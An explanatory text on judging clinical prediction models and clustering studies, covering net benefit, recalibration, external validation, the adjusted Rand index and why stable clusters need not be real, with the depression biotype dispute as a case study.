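The heart-attack model might still be useful. Its predictions were accurate between 5% and 10%, where doctors are more likely to face a choice, and a patient with a predicted risk of 60% would probably get the same treatment if the actual risk were 40%.

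### Check whether the model improves decisions

Net benefit measures usefulness by weighing correct alarms against false ones. The researcher first chooses a threshold t, the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. For n people,

net benefit = (true positives - w × false positives) / n, where w = t/(1 - t).

A counsellor who would phone any student whose risk of depression is at least 20% accepts four unnecessary calls for each useful one, so a false positive cancels w = 0.25 of the benefit of a true positive. Researchers compare the model with two simple policies, acting on everyone and acting on no one. Acting on no one has a net benefit of 0.

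Reorder, the best GLOBEM model on new cohorts, would flag about 50 of 100 students, 25 of the 45 with depression and 25 of the 55 without. At a threshold of t = 20%, its net benefit is (25 - 0.25 × 25)/100 = 0.19. Phoning everyone has a net benefit of (45 - 0.25 × 55)/100 = 0.31, so the counsellor should do that instead of using the model. The model is better than both phoning everyone and phoning no one only if her threshold is between 40% and 50%.

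This calculation assumes that the model gives only a yes or no at one fixed cut-off. If it gave well-calibrated probabilities, the counsellor could phone every student whose predicted risk is above her own threshold, and she would do at least as well as if she phoned everyone. Good calibration can therefore make a weak model harmless, but the model may still not be worth the cost of the sensors.

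### What recalibration can and cannot repair

If a model ranks people well but its predicted risks are too high, researchers can often correct the risks without rebuilding the model. One example is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report that by the end of a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, EuroSCORE's average predicted risk was 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died.

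The simplest recalibration shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. The log-odds of 7.6% are -2.50 and those of 2.8% are -3.55, so the shift is -1.05. This multiplies everyone's odds by e^(-1.05), or 0.35. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.0875, a risk of 8%. A predicted risk of 5% becomes 1.8%. Because patients' risks vary, the exact shift is slightly larger than this calculation from the averages, and fitting the calibration intercept gives its value. If the slope is also wrong, researchers can fit both a and b and use the resulting line to adjust every prediction.

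Recalibration can change many decisions. If surgeons discussed alternatives with every patient whose predicted risk was at least 10%, patients with original predictions between 10% and about 24% would qualify before recalibration but not after.

Recalibration can't improve the AUC, because adding the same amount to everyone's log-odds, or multiplying them by the same positive number, doesn't change how people are ranked. In GLOBEM, the link between morning phone use and depression reversed. A model that relied only on that feature would need a negative recalibration slope, which would reverse its predictions. In a model with many features, one slope can't correct a single reversed feature without distorting the others.

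Recalibration also can't correct errors that differ between groups. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for everyone, but the actual risk is 30% for students who live with their parents and 50% for those in halls. If the groups are equally large, the average prediction is already right, so recalibration changes nothing. It also can't restore missing inputs or correct a questionnaire that measures something else.

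A recalibrated model needs to be validated again on new data. Fitting the intercept to a cohort makes the average predicted risk match the observed rate in that cohort, so the match isn't evidence that the correction works elsewhere. A team could recalibrate its model on the 2020 GLOBEM cohort and test it on students who joined in 2021, but that would leave only 80 people to test. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should report any update, the updated model and its later performance.

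The correction can also go out of date. At the start of the EuroSCORE study, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and the death rate was 4.1%. A correction from that time would have multiplied the predicted odds of death by 0.72. Ten years later, the same correction would have reduced the average prediction from 7.6% to about 5.6%, still twice the actual death rate.

### How rare external validation is

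Reviews of wearable research find very few external validations. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found one among 42 studies that monitor mental health with phones and wearables. The median study had 60.5 participants. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) reports this result as only 2% of studies having an external validation.

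The 2% comes from a single study, so it is imprecise, and the true share could plausibly be as high as 13%. Shen and colleagues also included only journal articles on diagnosed disorders. The 2% therefore excludes conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, and studies of students who only filled in a screening questionnaire.

Other reviews also found little external validation. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* reports that 3 of 44 studies (7%) tested their models on independent data from another site or period, while 91% used only cross-validation within one cohort. In *Wearable Technology and Machine Learning for Prediction of Performance-Based and Patient-Reported Outcome*, which excluded psychiatric disorders, Milbourn, Lai and colleagues (2026) found 2 external validations in 18 studies. In *Perinatal Mental Health Detection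 and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, Sun, Che and colleagues (2026) found no independent external validation in 10 studies of pregnant women and new mothers.

Sun and colleagues also applied PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging prediction studies, which assesses a model's development and testing separately. They rated 12 of 15 assessments as high concern or high risk of bias, mainly because of small samples, limited validation, poor handling of missing data and possible overfitting.

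External validation is also rare outside wearables. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* reviewed 264 studies of all kinds of biomarkers and found that 20 (7.6%) used independent external validation. Only ten of those 20 reported figures that allow a comparison with the original accuracy. External validation is more common in at least one area of hospital care. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports it for one third of models in intensive care. Most of these validations used public databases, which are much easier to obtain for hospital records than for a particular set of sensors and questionnaires.

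The percentages also depend on what counts as external validation. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviewed seven models for complications of dialysis and found that one (14%) had been externally validated under a strict definition and three (43%) under a broader one. Small differences between the reviews therefore mean little, but most wearable models have never been externally tested, even under generous definitions.

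### One successful test or many?

Some journals require every paper on a new model to include an external validation, and researchers often call a model "validated" once it passes one. Collins and colleagues warn that readers can take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use. TRIPOD+AI therefore uses "evaluation" instead of "validation".

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is truly validated, because patients, measurements and medical practice differ between places and change over time. They also criticise common criteria for success, such as an AUC above 0.7 or a confidence interval that includes the original AUC. The second criterion is easier to meet in a small study, because the interval is wider. Suppose a model's AUC was 0.75 in development and is 0.61 in the new cohort. With 60 people, 27 of whom have the outcome, the interval is 0.47 to 0.75, so the model just passes.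 With 332 people, the upper limit drops to 0.67 and the same model fails.

Researchers used 24 cohorts from 16 countries to test a model that predicts death in hospital from covid-19. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range to expect in a new cohort, was 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital could therefore see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted number of deaths to almost twice that number. A test in only one hospital could have made the model look much better or much worse than it was on average.

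A confidence interval for a model's average performance narrows as researchers add cohorts, but a prediction interval for its performance in a new place can't become narrower than the real differences between places. Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to estimate those differences, for example by leaving out one cohort at a time during development. They add that requiring one external validation per paper may tempt researchers to report a setting where the model did well.

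Single tests are still useful. A clear failure in one relevant cohort refutes a claim that a model works everywhere. A hospital that wants to use a model also learns more from a large test on its own recent patients than from an average over 16 countries, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend such a local test before the model is introduced. But the result holds only for a limited time. Kopanitsa's four hospital systems had all passed validation before their calibration worsened in use, and Kopanitsa notes that current reporting guidelines offer little help with detecting this in routine use.

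Van Calster and colleagues have the stronger argument about general claims, but few wearable datasets can provide the estimate they ask for. GLOBEM covers only one university. In its yearly cohorts of 137 to 218 students, an AUC of 0.61 has a standard error between 0.04 and 0.05. Four yearly AUCs of 0.56, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.66 would therefore be consistent with either no real variation between years or a moderate amount.

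## What does the adjusted Rand index measure?

Nobody can observe a student's true subgroup, so researchers often compare a clustering with a second clustering of the same people, such as one from a different method or another month of data. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is one of the most common scores for this comparison. It is 1 when the two clusterings are identical and averages 0 when they agree only by chance, but the values in between are hard to interpret.

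### Counting pairs of people

Suppose two methods each divide the same 100 students into two groups of 50:

| | Method 2, group A | Method 2, group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Method 1, group A** | 40 | 10 |
| **Method 1, group B** | 10 | 40 |

The methods give 80 students the same letter, but the letters are arbitrary. If method 2 had swapped its two letters, the groups would be the same but only 20 students would have matching letters. Rand (1971) avoided this problem by counting pairs of people. Two clusterings agree on a pair if both put the two people in the same group or both put them in different groups. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which they agree.

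The 100 students form N = 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. A cell with 40 students contains 40 × 39/2 = 780 pairs and a cell with 10 contains 45, so both methods put T = 780 + 45 + 45 + 780 = 1,650 pairs together. Each method puts 2,450 pairs together, so 800 pairs are together only under method 1 and 800 only under method 2. Both methods separate the remaining 1,700. The Rand index is (1,650 + 1,700)/4,950 = 0.68.

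Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because two random splits of a class into halves would agree on about 50% of pairs. Chance agreement rises with the number of groups, since most pairs are then apart in both clusterings. Two random clusterings have a Rand index of about 0.68 with five equal groups and about 0.82 with ten. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives an example with 29 items and a table of random entries. Its Rand index is 0.677, the same as for the 100 students, but its ARI is -0.014.

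### Subtracting the agreement due to chance

Hubert and Arabie (1985) corrected the index by rescaling it:

ARI = (Rand index - expected Rand index) / (1 - expected Rand index).

Morey and Agresti had proposed a correction a year earlier, but *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* (2020) notes that they mistook the expected value of a square for the square of the expected value.

The expected Rand index comes from a random model called the permutation model. Imagine writing each student's group under method 2 on a card, shuffling the 100 cards and dealing one to each student. The groups still have 50 members each, but membership no longer has anything to do with method 1. If method 1 puts P pairs together and method 2 puts Q together, a random pair is together under method 1 with probability P/N and, after the shuffle, under method 2 with probability Q/N. The expected number of pairs together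 in both is therefore N × (P/N) × (Q/N) = PQ/N. In the notation of Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, the formula becomes

ARI = (T - PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 - PQ/N).

T is the sum of n(n - 1)/2 over all cells of the table, where n is the count in each cell. P and Q are the same sum for the row totals and the column totals, respectively. For the 100 students, PQ/N = 2,450²/4,950 = 1,212.6, so the ARI is (1,650 - 1,212.6)/(2,450 - 1,212.6) = 0.35.

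Now suppose that each method finds a large group of 95 students and a small group of 5:

| | Method 2, large group | Method 2, small group |
|---|---|---|
| **Method 1, large group** | 90 | 5 |
| **Method 1, small group** | 5 | 0 |

The methods now agree on 90 students instead of 80, and the Rand index rises to 0.82. But T is 4,025, P and Q are both 4,475, and PQ/N is 4,045.6, so the ARI is -20.6/429.4 = -0.05.

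The low score is justified because shuffling the cards would produce 90.5 matches on average, so 90 is no better than chance. No student is in the small group under both methods, so a counselling service that wanted to contact that group would get two entirely different lists.

A slightly negative ARI like this one is an ordinary chance result. Chacón and Rastrojo (2020) proved in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* that the index can't fall below -0.5, although *Multi-omics integration in allergy, viral infections and asthma* gives its range as -1 to 1. Even reaching -0.5 requires a comparison of only three people.

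### How many people switch groups?

For two equal groups, there is a simple way to translate the ARI into people. Suppose a share e of people switch groups between the clusterings, equally in both directions. The clusterings disagree on a pair if exactly one of its two members switched, which happens with a probability of about 2e(1 - e). By chance, they would disagree on half of all pairs. Therefore

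ARI ≈ 1 - 2e(1 - e)/0.5 = (1 - 2e)².

With e = 0.2, as in the balanced table, this gives 0.36, close to the exact 0.35. Conversely, an ARI of 0.89 means that about 3% of people switched, and an ARI of 0.5 means that about 15% did.

If the K groups are equal in size and the switchers spread evenly over the other groups, the approximation becomes (1 - eK/(K - 1))². *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance and the adjusted Rand* (Chacón, 2019) describes a clustering of 150 iris flowers from three species that misplaced three. With e = 3/150 = 0.02 and K = 3, the formula gives (1 - 0.02 × 3/2)² = 0.94, which is also the exact ARI.

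### Group sizes and the number of groups

The ARI can be very different even when the same share of people switch groups. Suppose 100 people form five groups of 20, and four members of each group move, one to each of the other groups. Then 80 people still match, and the ARI is 0.54. It is 0.35 when the same share switches between two equal groups. Chacón gives two tables for 20 people, 16 of whom match in each. In one, both clusterings have groups of 18 and 2, but the two small groups have no members in common, and the ARI is -0.10. In the other, one clustering has groups of 11 and 9, the second moves four people from the smaller group to the larger, and the ARI is 0.33.

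The ARI and the share of switchers can rank two clusterings in opposite orders. Chacón compared two clusterings of 8,183 cells from a lymphoma patient with an expert's five groups. Matching the expert's groups required relabeling 9.1% of the cells in the first clustering, which had an ARI of 0.89, and 12.7% in the second, which had a higher ARI of 0.90.

Large groups dominate the index because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of group size. Warrens and van der Hoef illustrate this with 56 people in two groups of 20 and two groups of 8. The ARI is 0.90 when the clusterings agree perfectly on the large groups but completely mix up the small ones, and 0.36 when the reverse is true. A study could report an excellent ARI even though its rarest subgroup, perhaps the one doctors care about most, was unreliable.

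Warrens and van der Hoef recommend reporting a separate score for each group. Each score is based on the share of the group's pairs that stay together in the other clustering, corrected for chance. When the small groups are mixed up, they score 0.20 and the large ones score 1. The unweighted average of the four scores is 0.60, much lower than the ARI of 0.90. Such averages have been tested much less than the ARI, so the separate scores are safer to report alongside it.

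The ARI also penalises a difference in the number of groups. Suppose one study divides 100 patients into two groups of 50, and another splits each of those groups in half. The studies don't contradict each other, but the ARI is only 0.49. In *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026) describe a hierarchical version that replaces (P + Q)/2 in the formula with the smaller of P and Q. This version equals 1 whenever one clustering only subdivides the other.

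### The same people, with definite labels

The ARI requires two labels for every person, so researchers can't use it to directly compare subgroups found in the 2019 GLOBEM cohort with subgroups found in the 2021 cohort, except for students who were in both. One way to get two labels for every 2021 student is to assign each of them to the nearest cluster centre from 2019, then cluster the 2021 data separately. The ARI can then be computed between the two sets of labels.

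The standard ARI also requires definite labels, so for a Gaussian mixture model it uses only each student's most probable group. With two groups, a student whose probability for one group falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as switching, while one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as unchanged. *Mixture Multilevel SEM vs. Multilevel SEM for comparing structural relations across groups* computes the ARI from definite labels and examines the highest probabilities separately. *Adjusted Concordance Index, an extension of the Adjusted Rand index* (2015) instead extends the index to partial memberships.

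### Where the cut-offs come from

On a widely quoted scale, an ARI above 0.90 is excellent, above 0.80 good, above 0.65 moderate and anything lower poor. Papers usually attribute the scale to a 2004 article by Steinley. It was meant for judging how well an algorithm recovers groups the researcher already knows, not for deciding whether patient subgroups are reliable enough to use.

Chacón also criticises the design of Steinley's simulations. They started from perfect agreement and moved 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the items to other groups, which made small and large disagreements about equally common. When Chacón listed all 2.8 million possible tables for 20 items in three groups, the distribution of disagreement was very different.

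The approximation shows what the cut-offs mean in people:

| ARI | Share who switch, two equal groups | Share who switch, five equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.65 | 10% | 16% |

Whether 10% is too many depends on what the subgroups are for. It may hardly matter in a study that describes students' sleep habits, but it could be unacceptable if the subgroup determined who received a drug.

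How to interpret a score also depends on what the researchers are comparing. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) discusses a benchmark of eight clustering methods on 112 datasets with known labels. At least one method scored above 0.9 on only 7 of the datasets, and no method scored above 0.2 on 42 of them. Two runs of k-means on the same data can easily score above 0.9 when compared with each other, so a cut-off of 0.9 can be very strict for comparisons with known labels but lenient for comparisons between runs.

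Other sources are more cautious about interpreting values between 0 and 1. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) explains only what 1, 0 and negative values mean. Warrens and van der Hoef give 0.95 and 0.50 only as examples of values that might indicate high and poor agreement for individual groups.

### Which clusterings count as random?

The ARI's zero point depends on the permutation model, which keeps the group sizes fixed. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, object that k-means fixes only the number of groups, and that group sizes can vary greatly between runs. One of their alternatives treats every possible division into K groups as equally likely. For 100 people and two groups, most divisions are close to 50/50, so the expected Rand index is 0.5. The lopsided table, with its Rand index of 0.82, would then score (0.82 - 0.5)/(1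 - 0.5) = 0.64 instead of -0.05.

This alternative raises the score because both methods found a 95/5 split, even though they put different people in the small group. For patient subgroups, the main question is usually who belongs to them, so the permutation model seems the better default. But the scores differ enough between the two models that it is worth stating which one a study used.

*Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* argues that the permutation model is also unsuitable when the two clusterings depend on each other, and that it ignores the randomness of sampling patients. The paper proposes a correction based on a multinomial distribution. However, replacing the model requires care because, as Lippitt and colleagues show, some combinations of index and random model do not average 0 under chance.

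### Other ways to compare two clusterings

The table compares several measures on the two examples with 100 students. Variation of information is a distance, so lower values mean more agreement.

| Measure | Balanced groups (50/50) | Lopsided groups (95/5) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who match | 80% | 90% |
| Rand index | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Jaccard index | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Variation of information | 1.00 | 0.39 |
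| Adjusted mutual information | 0.27 | -0.01 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.35 | -0.05 |

Only the two adjusted measures identify the lopsided result as chance agreement.

The share of people who match is the easiest measure to explain. Chacón notes that it is also lowest when the clusterings are unrelated, which is a sensible worst case. Steinley argues against using such rates to judge clusterings, and the lopsided example shows the danger. The share is still useful next to the ARI, especially if researchers also print the full table.

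The Jaccard index is the number of pairs that both clusterings put together, divided by the number that at least one puts together. It ignores pairs that are apart in both, but it doesn't correct for chance. It is probably most useful for a single subgroup, as the number of people in the subgroup under both clusterings divided by the number in it under at least one. For the lopsided example, this gives 90/100 = 0.90 for the large group and 0/10 = 0 for the small one, which shows that the small group was not reproduced.

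Mutual information measures how much knowing a person's group in one clustering reduces the uncertainty about their group in the other. The uncertainty in a clustering is its entropy, H = -Σ p ln(p), where p is the share of people in each group. For clusterings U and V, the mutual information is MI = H(U) + H(V) - H(U,V), where H(U,V) is the entropy of the cells in the contingency table of U and V. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects MI for chance with the same shuffling model as the ARI.

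Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend the ARI when the reference clustering has large groups of equal size, and AMI when it has unequal groups, some of them small. In one example, the reference clustering has three groups of 10 and one of 70. One candidate clustering captures 8, 7 and 7 members of the small groups and no outsiders. Another captures 7 members of each but adds 3 outsiders to each group. The candidate without outsiders scores higher on AMI, while the ARI is slightly higher for the other one (0.78 versus 0.74). AMI would be the better choice if treating someone outside the subgroup could cause harm.

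Variation of information is H(U) + H(V) - 2MI. Unlike the ARI, it is a true distance, so going from one clustering to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. This makes it suitable for mapping how far apart many clusterings are. Its weakness is again chance agreement. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* found that it can favour clusterings with one-person groups, even when any random choice of that person would do about as well.

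### Permutation tests and intervals

Researchers can use a permutation test to check whether the agreement is greater than expected by chance. They shuffle one set of labels many times and compute the ARI each time. With 9,999 shuffles, for example, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an ARI at least as high as the observed ARI)/10,000. For the lopsided table, about 77% of shuffles produce the same table and the rest produce a higher ARI, so the p-value is 1. For the balanced table, almost no shuffle would reach 0.35, so the p-value would be about 0.0001.

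Romano and colleagues offer a method that needs no shuffling. They calculate z, the number of standard deviations the Rand index is above its expected value, and show that the p-value is below 1/(1 + z²). For the balanced table, z is about 25, so the p-value is below 0.002.

An ARI can have a small p-value even when agreement is poor. With 100 people in two equal groups, an ARI of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.03, although 38 people switch groups.

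A confidence interval is more informative. Researchers can draw 100 students at random with replacement, keep both labels of each student, compute the ARI, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval. For two equal groups, a quick calculation gives a similar answer. If 20 of 100 students switch, the standard error of the share who switch is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, so its 95% interval is about 12% to 28%. Using these two shares as e in (1 - 2e)² gives an ARI between about 0.19 and 0.58.

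This interval treats each student's two labels as fixed. However, a different sample of students could also have led the methods to form different groups. To measure that uncertainty, researchers have to repeat the clustering on resampled data.

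## What does stability under resampling show, and what can it not show?

Researchers repeat a clustering on resampled data to find out how much its subgroups depend on which people happened to enrol. If leaving out a tenth of the participants moves half of the others to a different subgroup, the subgroups are unreliable. A stable result is much harder to interpret, because a clustering can be highly stable even when the data contain no separate groups.

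### Resample, recluster, compare

Stability checks differ in detail, but most follow a scheme that von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes:

1. Create many altered versions of the data, for example by drawing a random 80% of the people each time.
2. Run the same clustering method, with the same number of clusters K, on each version.
3. Measure how well the resulting clusterings agree, for example with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), and average the scores.

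Instead of drawing a subsample, researchers can add random noise to the measurements or use the bootstrap. A bootstrap sample is as large as the original but drawn with replacement, so some people appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.

Two random 80% subsamples share about 64% of the full sample, and researchers can compute the ARI on those people. Two separate halves of a sample share nobody, so researchers must first assign each person to one of the other half's clusters, such as the one with the nearest centre.

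The test gets harder as researchers leave out more people. If they leave out very few, the method will return nearly the same clusters every time, which von Luxburg calls trivial stability. If they leave out too many, a small subgroup may have too few members left for the method to find it. Von Luxburg notes that the right balance is hard to specify in general.

### Checking each subgroup and each pair of people

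An average ARI can hide an unreliable small subgroup, so Hennig's method scores each subgroup separately. For each bootstrap sample, it finds the new cluster that best matches the original subgroup and computes their Jaccard index, which is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. The calculation includes only people in the bootstrap sample.

Suppose a subgroup has 40 members, 25 of whom are in one bootstrap sample. If the best-matching cluster found in that sample has 30 members, including 22 of those 25, the Jaccard index is 22/(25 + 30 - 22) = 0.67. The method averages the index over many samples. As a rough guide, Hennig considers an average of at least 0.75 stable and distrusts subgroups below 0.6.

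Consensus clustering records how often each pair of people ends up in the same cluster when both are in the subsample. If two students are both in 64 of 100 subsamples and share a cluster in 60 of those, their consensus value is 60/64, or about 0.94. The values for all pairs form a consensus matrix. If the clustering is stable, nearly all values are close to 0 or 1, and sorting the people by cluster makes the high values form blocks along the diagonal. Researchers can cluster the matrix to get the final subgroups and use it to identify people whose membership keeps changing.

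### Cutting a single bell curve in half

Suppose sleep duration in a large population follows a single bell curve, with no separate types of sleeper. A researcher recruits 332 people and uses their average sleep duration as the cutoff between "short" and "long" sleepers. Another researcher does the same with 332 different people. We can compare the two cutoffs by applying both to the same people.

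The average of 332 people has a standard error of 1/√332 = 0.055 standard deviations. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.055 = 0.078, so the two cuts are about 0.062 apart on average. The bell curve is 0.40 high at its centre, so about 0.40 × 0.062 = 2.5% of people fall between the cuts and switch groups. The ARI is therefore about (1 - 2 × 0.025)² = 0.90.

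These data contain no clusters, yet that value is on the border between good and excellent on a common scale and slightly above the 0.89 that Soley and colleagues report for their two sleep subgroups.

The same example shows how much the score depends on the share of people left out:

| Comparison | People who switch, on average | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| All 332 people, and all but one | 0.1% | 0.996 |
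| All 332 people, and a random 90% | 0.6% | 0.98 |
| All 332 people, and a random 50% | 1.7% | 0.93 |
| Two separate samples of 332 | 2.5% | 0.90 |
| Two separate halves of 166 | 3.5% | 0.87 |

Bootstrapping is about as hard a test as drawing a random half of the data. Under bootstrapping, each half of the bell curve would have an average Jaccard index of about 0.97, far above Hennig's threshold of 0.75. A consensus matrix from 80% subsamples would show two clear blocks, because only about 4% of people are close enough to the cut to switch groups regularly.

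K-means with two clusters cuts at the midpoint between the cluster centres. Both centres depend on where the cut is, so the cut varies about 1.7 times as much between samples as the average does, by a large-sample approximation. About 4% of people would switch clusters between two samples of 332, and the ARI would be about 0.85. The average silhouette score would be about 0.55, which is reasonable by the usual rule of thumb.

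Larger samples make the split even more stable. With 3,320 people in each sample, cutting at the average gives an ARI of 0.97. A high ARI in a large hospital database is therefore weaker evidence of separate groups than the same ARI in a small student cohort.

### Why a clustering can be stable without clusters

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) proved in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that this problem extends beyond bell curves. Their theorem covers methods that, like k-means, look for the division of the data that minimizes an objective function. If exactly one division of the whole population minimizes that function, the method will almost certainly find a division close to it when the sample is large enough. Two large samples will therefore give divisions that are close to each other.

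Clusters can be stable under resampling even when there are no gaps between them. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best division into k clusters is always k equal intervals. With enough data, k-means is therefore stable for any number of clusters, although none of them is a distinct group.

Clustering can be unstable when several ways of dividing the data are equally good. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of data spread evenly over two intervals, 0 to 4 and 12 to 16, which clearly form two groups. If the researcher asks for three clusters, the method has to split one of the intervals, and either split is equally good, so the result varies from sample to sample. But if the second interval contains slightly more of the data, splitting it becomes the better choice. Given enough data, three clusters is then a stable result, even though it is wrong. They conclude that stability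 is poorly suited to choosing the number of clusters.

Von Luxburg later gave a more favourable assessment. The theorem assumes that the method always finds the best division, but a single run of k-means can get stuck in a worse one, depending on where its centres start. If there are two well-separated groups and three centres, k-means splits whichever group receives two starting centres. About half the runs split one group and half split the other, and this disagreement shows that three clusters are too many. With two centres, nearly every run finds the two groups. With fewer centres than groups, the result can be stable or unstable.

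The proof behind this defence covers only simple cases, and von Luxburg expects the result to hold for a small number of well-separated, compact groups. Researchers also often weaken the defence by keeping the best of several k-means runs, which brings them closer to the theorem's ideal method and removes much of the variation that would have revealed a wrong K.

Even when the method always finds the best division, its boundaries shift slightly from sample to sample, and more people switch groups if a boundary runs through a crowded region. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that the share of people in a narrow strip around the boundaries sets an upper limit on instability. High instability is therefore a sign of crowded boundaries, but stable clusterings can have crowded boundaries too, as the paper's constructed examples show.

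### Comparing with data that have no clusters

Researchers can address this problem by measuring how stable and well separated clusters look in data with no groups. They fit a model without clusters to the real data, such as a single bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations. They then simulate perhaps 999 datasets of the same size from it, run the whole clustering procedure on each, including the choice of K, and record the stability and silhouette scores. If 200 simulated datasets score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is about 0.20, so the real score is not unusual for data without clusters.

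A stability score is more informative when compared with the score for a population without separate groups. For two samples of 332 people from one bell curve, k-means had an ARI of about 0.85. If the population were two equally large groups with centres four standard deviations apart, the ARI would be about 0.98. A researcher told only that the ARI was "above 0.8" couldn't distinguish the two cases.

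The choice of no-cluster model affects how stable the real data look by comparison. Von Luxburg describes a common alternative that shuffles each feature separately among the people, which also destroys the correlations between features. Suppose people who sleep longer also sleep more efficiently, so that the data form one long, narrow cloud. K-means will cut it across the middle in nearly every sample. After shuffling, the cloud is round, and cuts in many directions are about equally good. The clustering will then look more stable on the real data than on the shuffled data, although neither has clusters.

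Data simulated from a single bell-shaped distribution keep the correlations in the real data but not the skew, so skewed real data could score higher than the simulated data without containing separate groups. A low p-value therefore rules out only the simulated model. A high p-value doesn't prove that there are no groups, especially in a small sample.

### Four biotypes of depression

A dispute over subtypes of depression shows why these checks matter. Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, used scans of patients at rest to look for subtypes. The scans were functional MRI, which tracks activity across the brain. For each patient, they calculated how strongly the signals from each pair of 258 brain regions correlated, which gave about 33,000 connectivity features.

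The researchers kept the brain features most related to 17 depressive symptoms and applied canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of brain features and the weighted sum of symptoms that correlate most strongly with each other. It produced two brain scores for each patient, one related to loss of pleasure and slowed movement, the other to anxiety and insomnia.

They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every patient as a separate cluster and repeatedly merges similar clusters. This divided 220 patients into four "biotypes", each with 20% to 34% of the patients. They chose four partly because it maximised the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the variance between clusters with the variance within them. The biotypes were stable in random subsamples and predicted which patients responded to transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic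 pulses to the brain.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, applied the same procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. At first the results looked just as impressive, with two correlations between brain scores and symptoms of 0.99 and 0.97, and clustering indices that favoured three clusters. Dinga and colleagues then added three checks.

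They first tested the correlations by shuffling the symptoms among the patients 1,999 times and repeating the whole analysis each time, including the selection of features. Correlations as high as 0.99 were common in the shuffled data (p = 0.64). A standard test that ignored the selection step had given p < 0.0001. In patients left out of the analysis, the average correlations were 0.07 and -0.07. The procedure could fit almost any pattern because it had little more than one patient per variable, while textbooks recommend at least ten.

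They then compared the clusters with data simulated from a single bell-shaped distribution. The real data's Calinski-Harabasz index (109, p = 0.45) and average silhouette (0.34, p = 0.19) were not unusual for data without clusters.

Finally, Dinga and colleagues tested stability by leaving out one patient at a time and repeating the feature selection, the correlation analysis and the clustering. This is about the mildest test possible, and even an arbitrary cut through a bell curve passes it with an ARI of 0.996. The biotypes failed it, because removing a single patient could change the brain scores and the clusters considerably. According to Dinga and colleagues, the original study had resampled patients only after selecting the features and computing the brain scores, so its check left out the least stable part of the procedure.

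The Dutch study is not a direct replication, so its failure to find biotypes can't prove that the original ones were spurious. A quarter of its patients had an anxiety disorder without depression, and 30% were not actively depressed when scanned, whereas the original patients had active depression that had resisted treatment. The Dutch study also used a different symptom questionnaire.

The criticism of the original methods is stronger because it doesn't depend on who the Dutch patients were. Drysdale and colleagues had not tested their clusters against a model without clusters. They did assign 92 further patients to biotypes using only brain scans, and the biotypes' symptom profiles resembled those in the original group. Dinga and colleagues accept this as indirect evidence of a real link between brain connectivity and symptoms. However, a continuous link could produce the same result, because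 if symptoms change gradually along the two brain scores, patients in the same quarter of the range will tend to have similar symptoms in any sample.

The distinction affects treatment. If patients are sorted into separate biotypes, a small change in a brain score could move a patient from one biotype to another and lower her predicted chance of responding from, say, 80% to 20%. Dinga and colleagues argue that predicting response directly from the continuous scores would avoid such jumps and use more of the information.

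### Later studies of the biotypes

Members of the original team returned to the question with a larger sample and a method less prone to overfitting. In *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity*, Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues (2024) analysed 328 patients, including some from the first study, all scanned on the same machine. They penalised large weights in the correlation analysis and tested it on held-out patients. Three pairs of brain and symptom scores passed this test, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.47, which are much lower than the near-perfect correlations of the earlier studies but far more credible.

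The clustering again gave four subtypes, which differed in their symptoms and their response to magnetic stimulation. This result is better evidence for a link between brain and symptoms than for separate groups. Dunlop and colleagues tested the clusters against results from data in which they had shuffled the patients' symptoms. Shuffling breaks the link between brain and symptoms, so the comparison doesn't test the clusters against a population in which that link is real and continuous. They also measured stability by reclustering random subsets of two-thirds of the patients, but clusters can also be stable when patients vary along a continuum.

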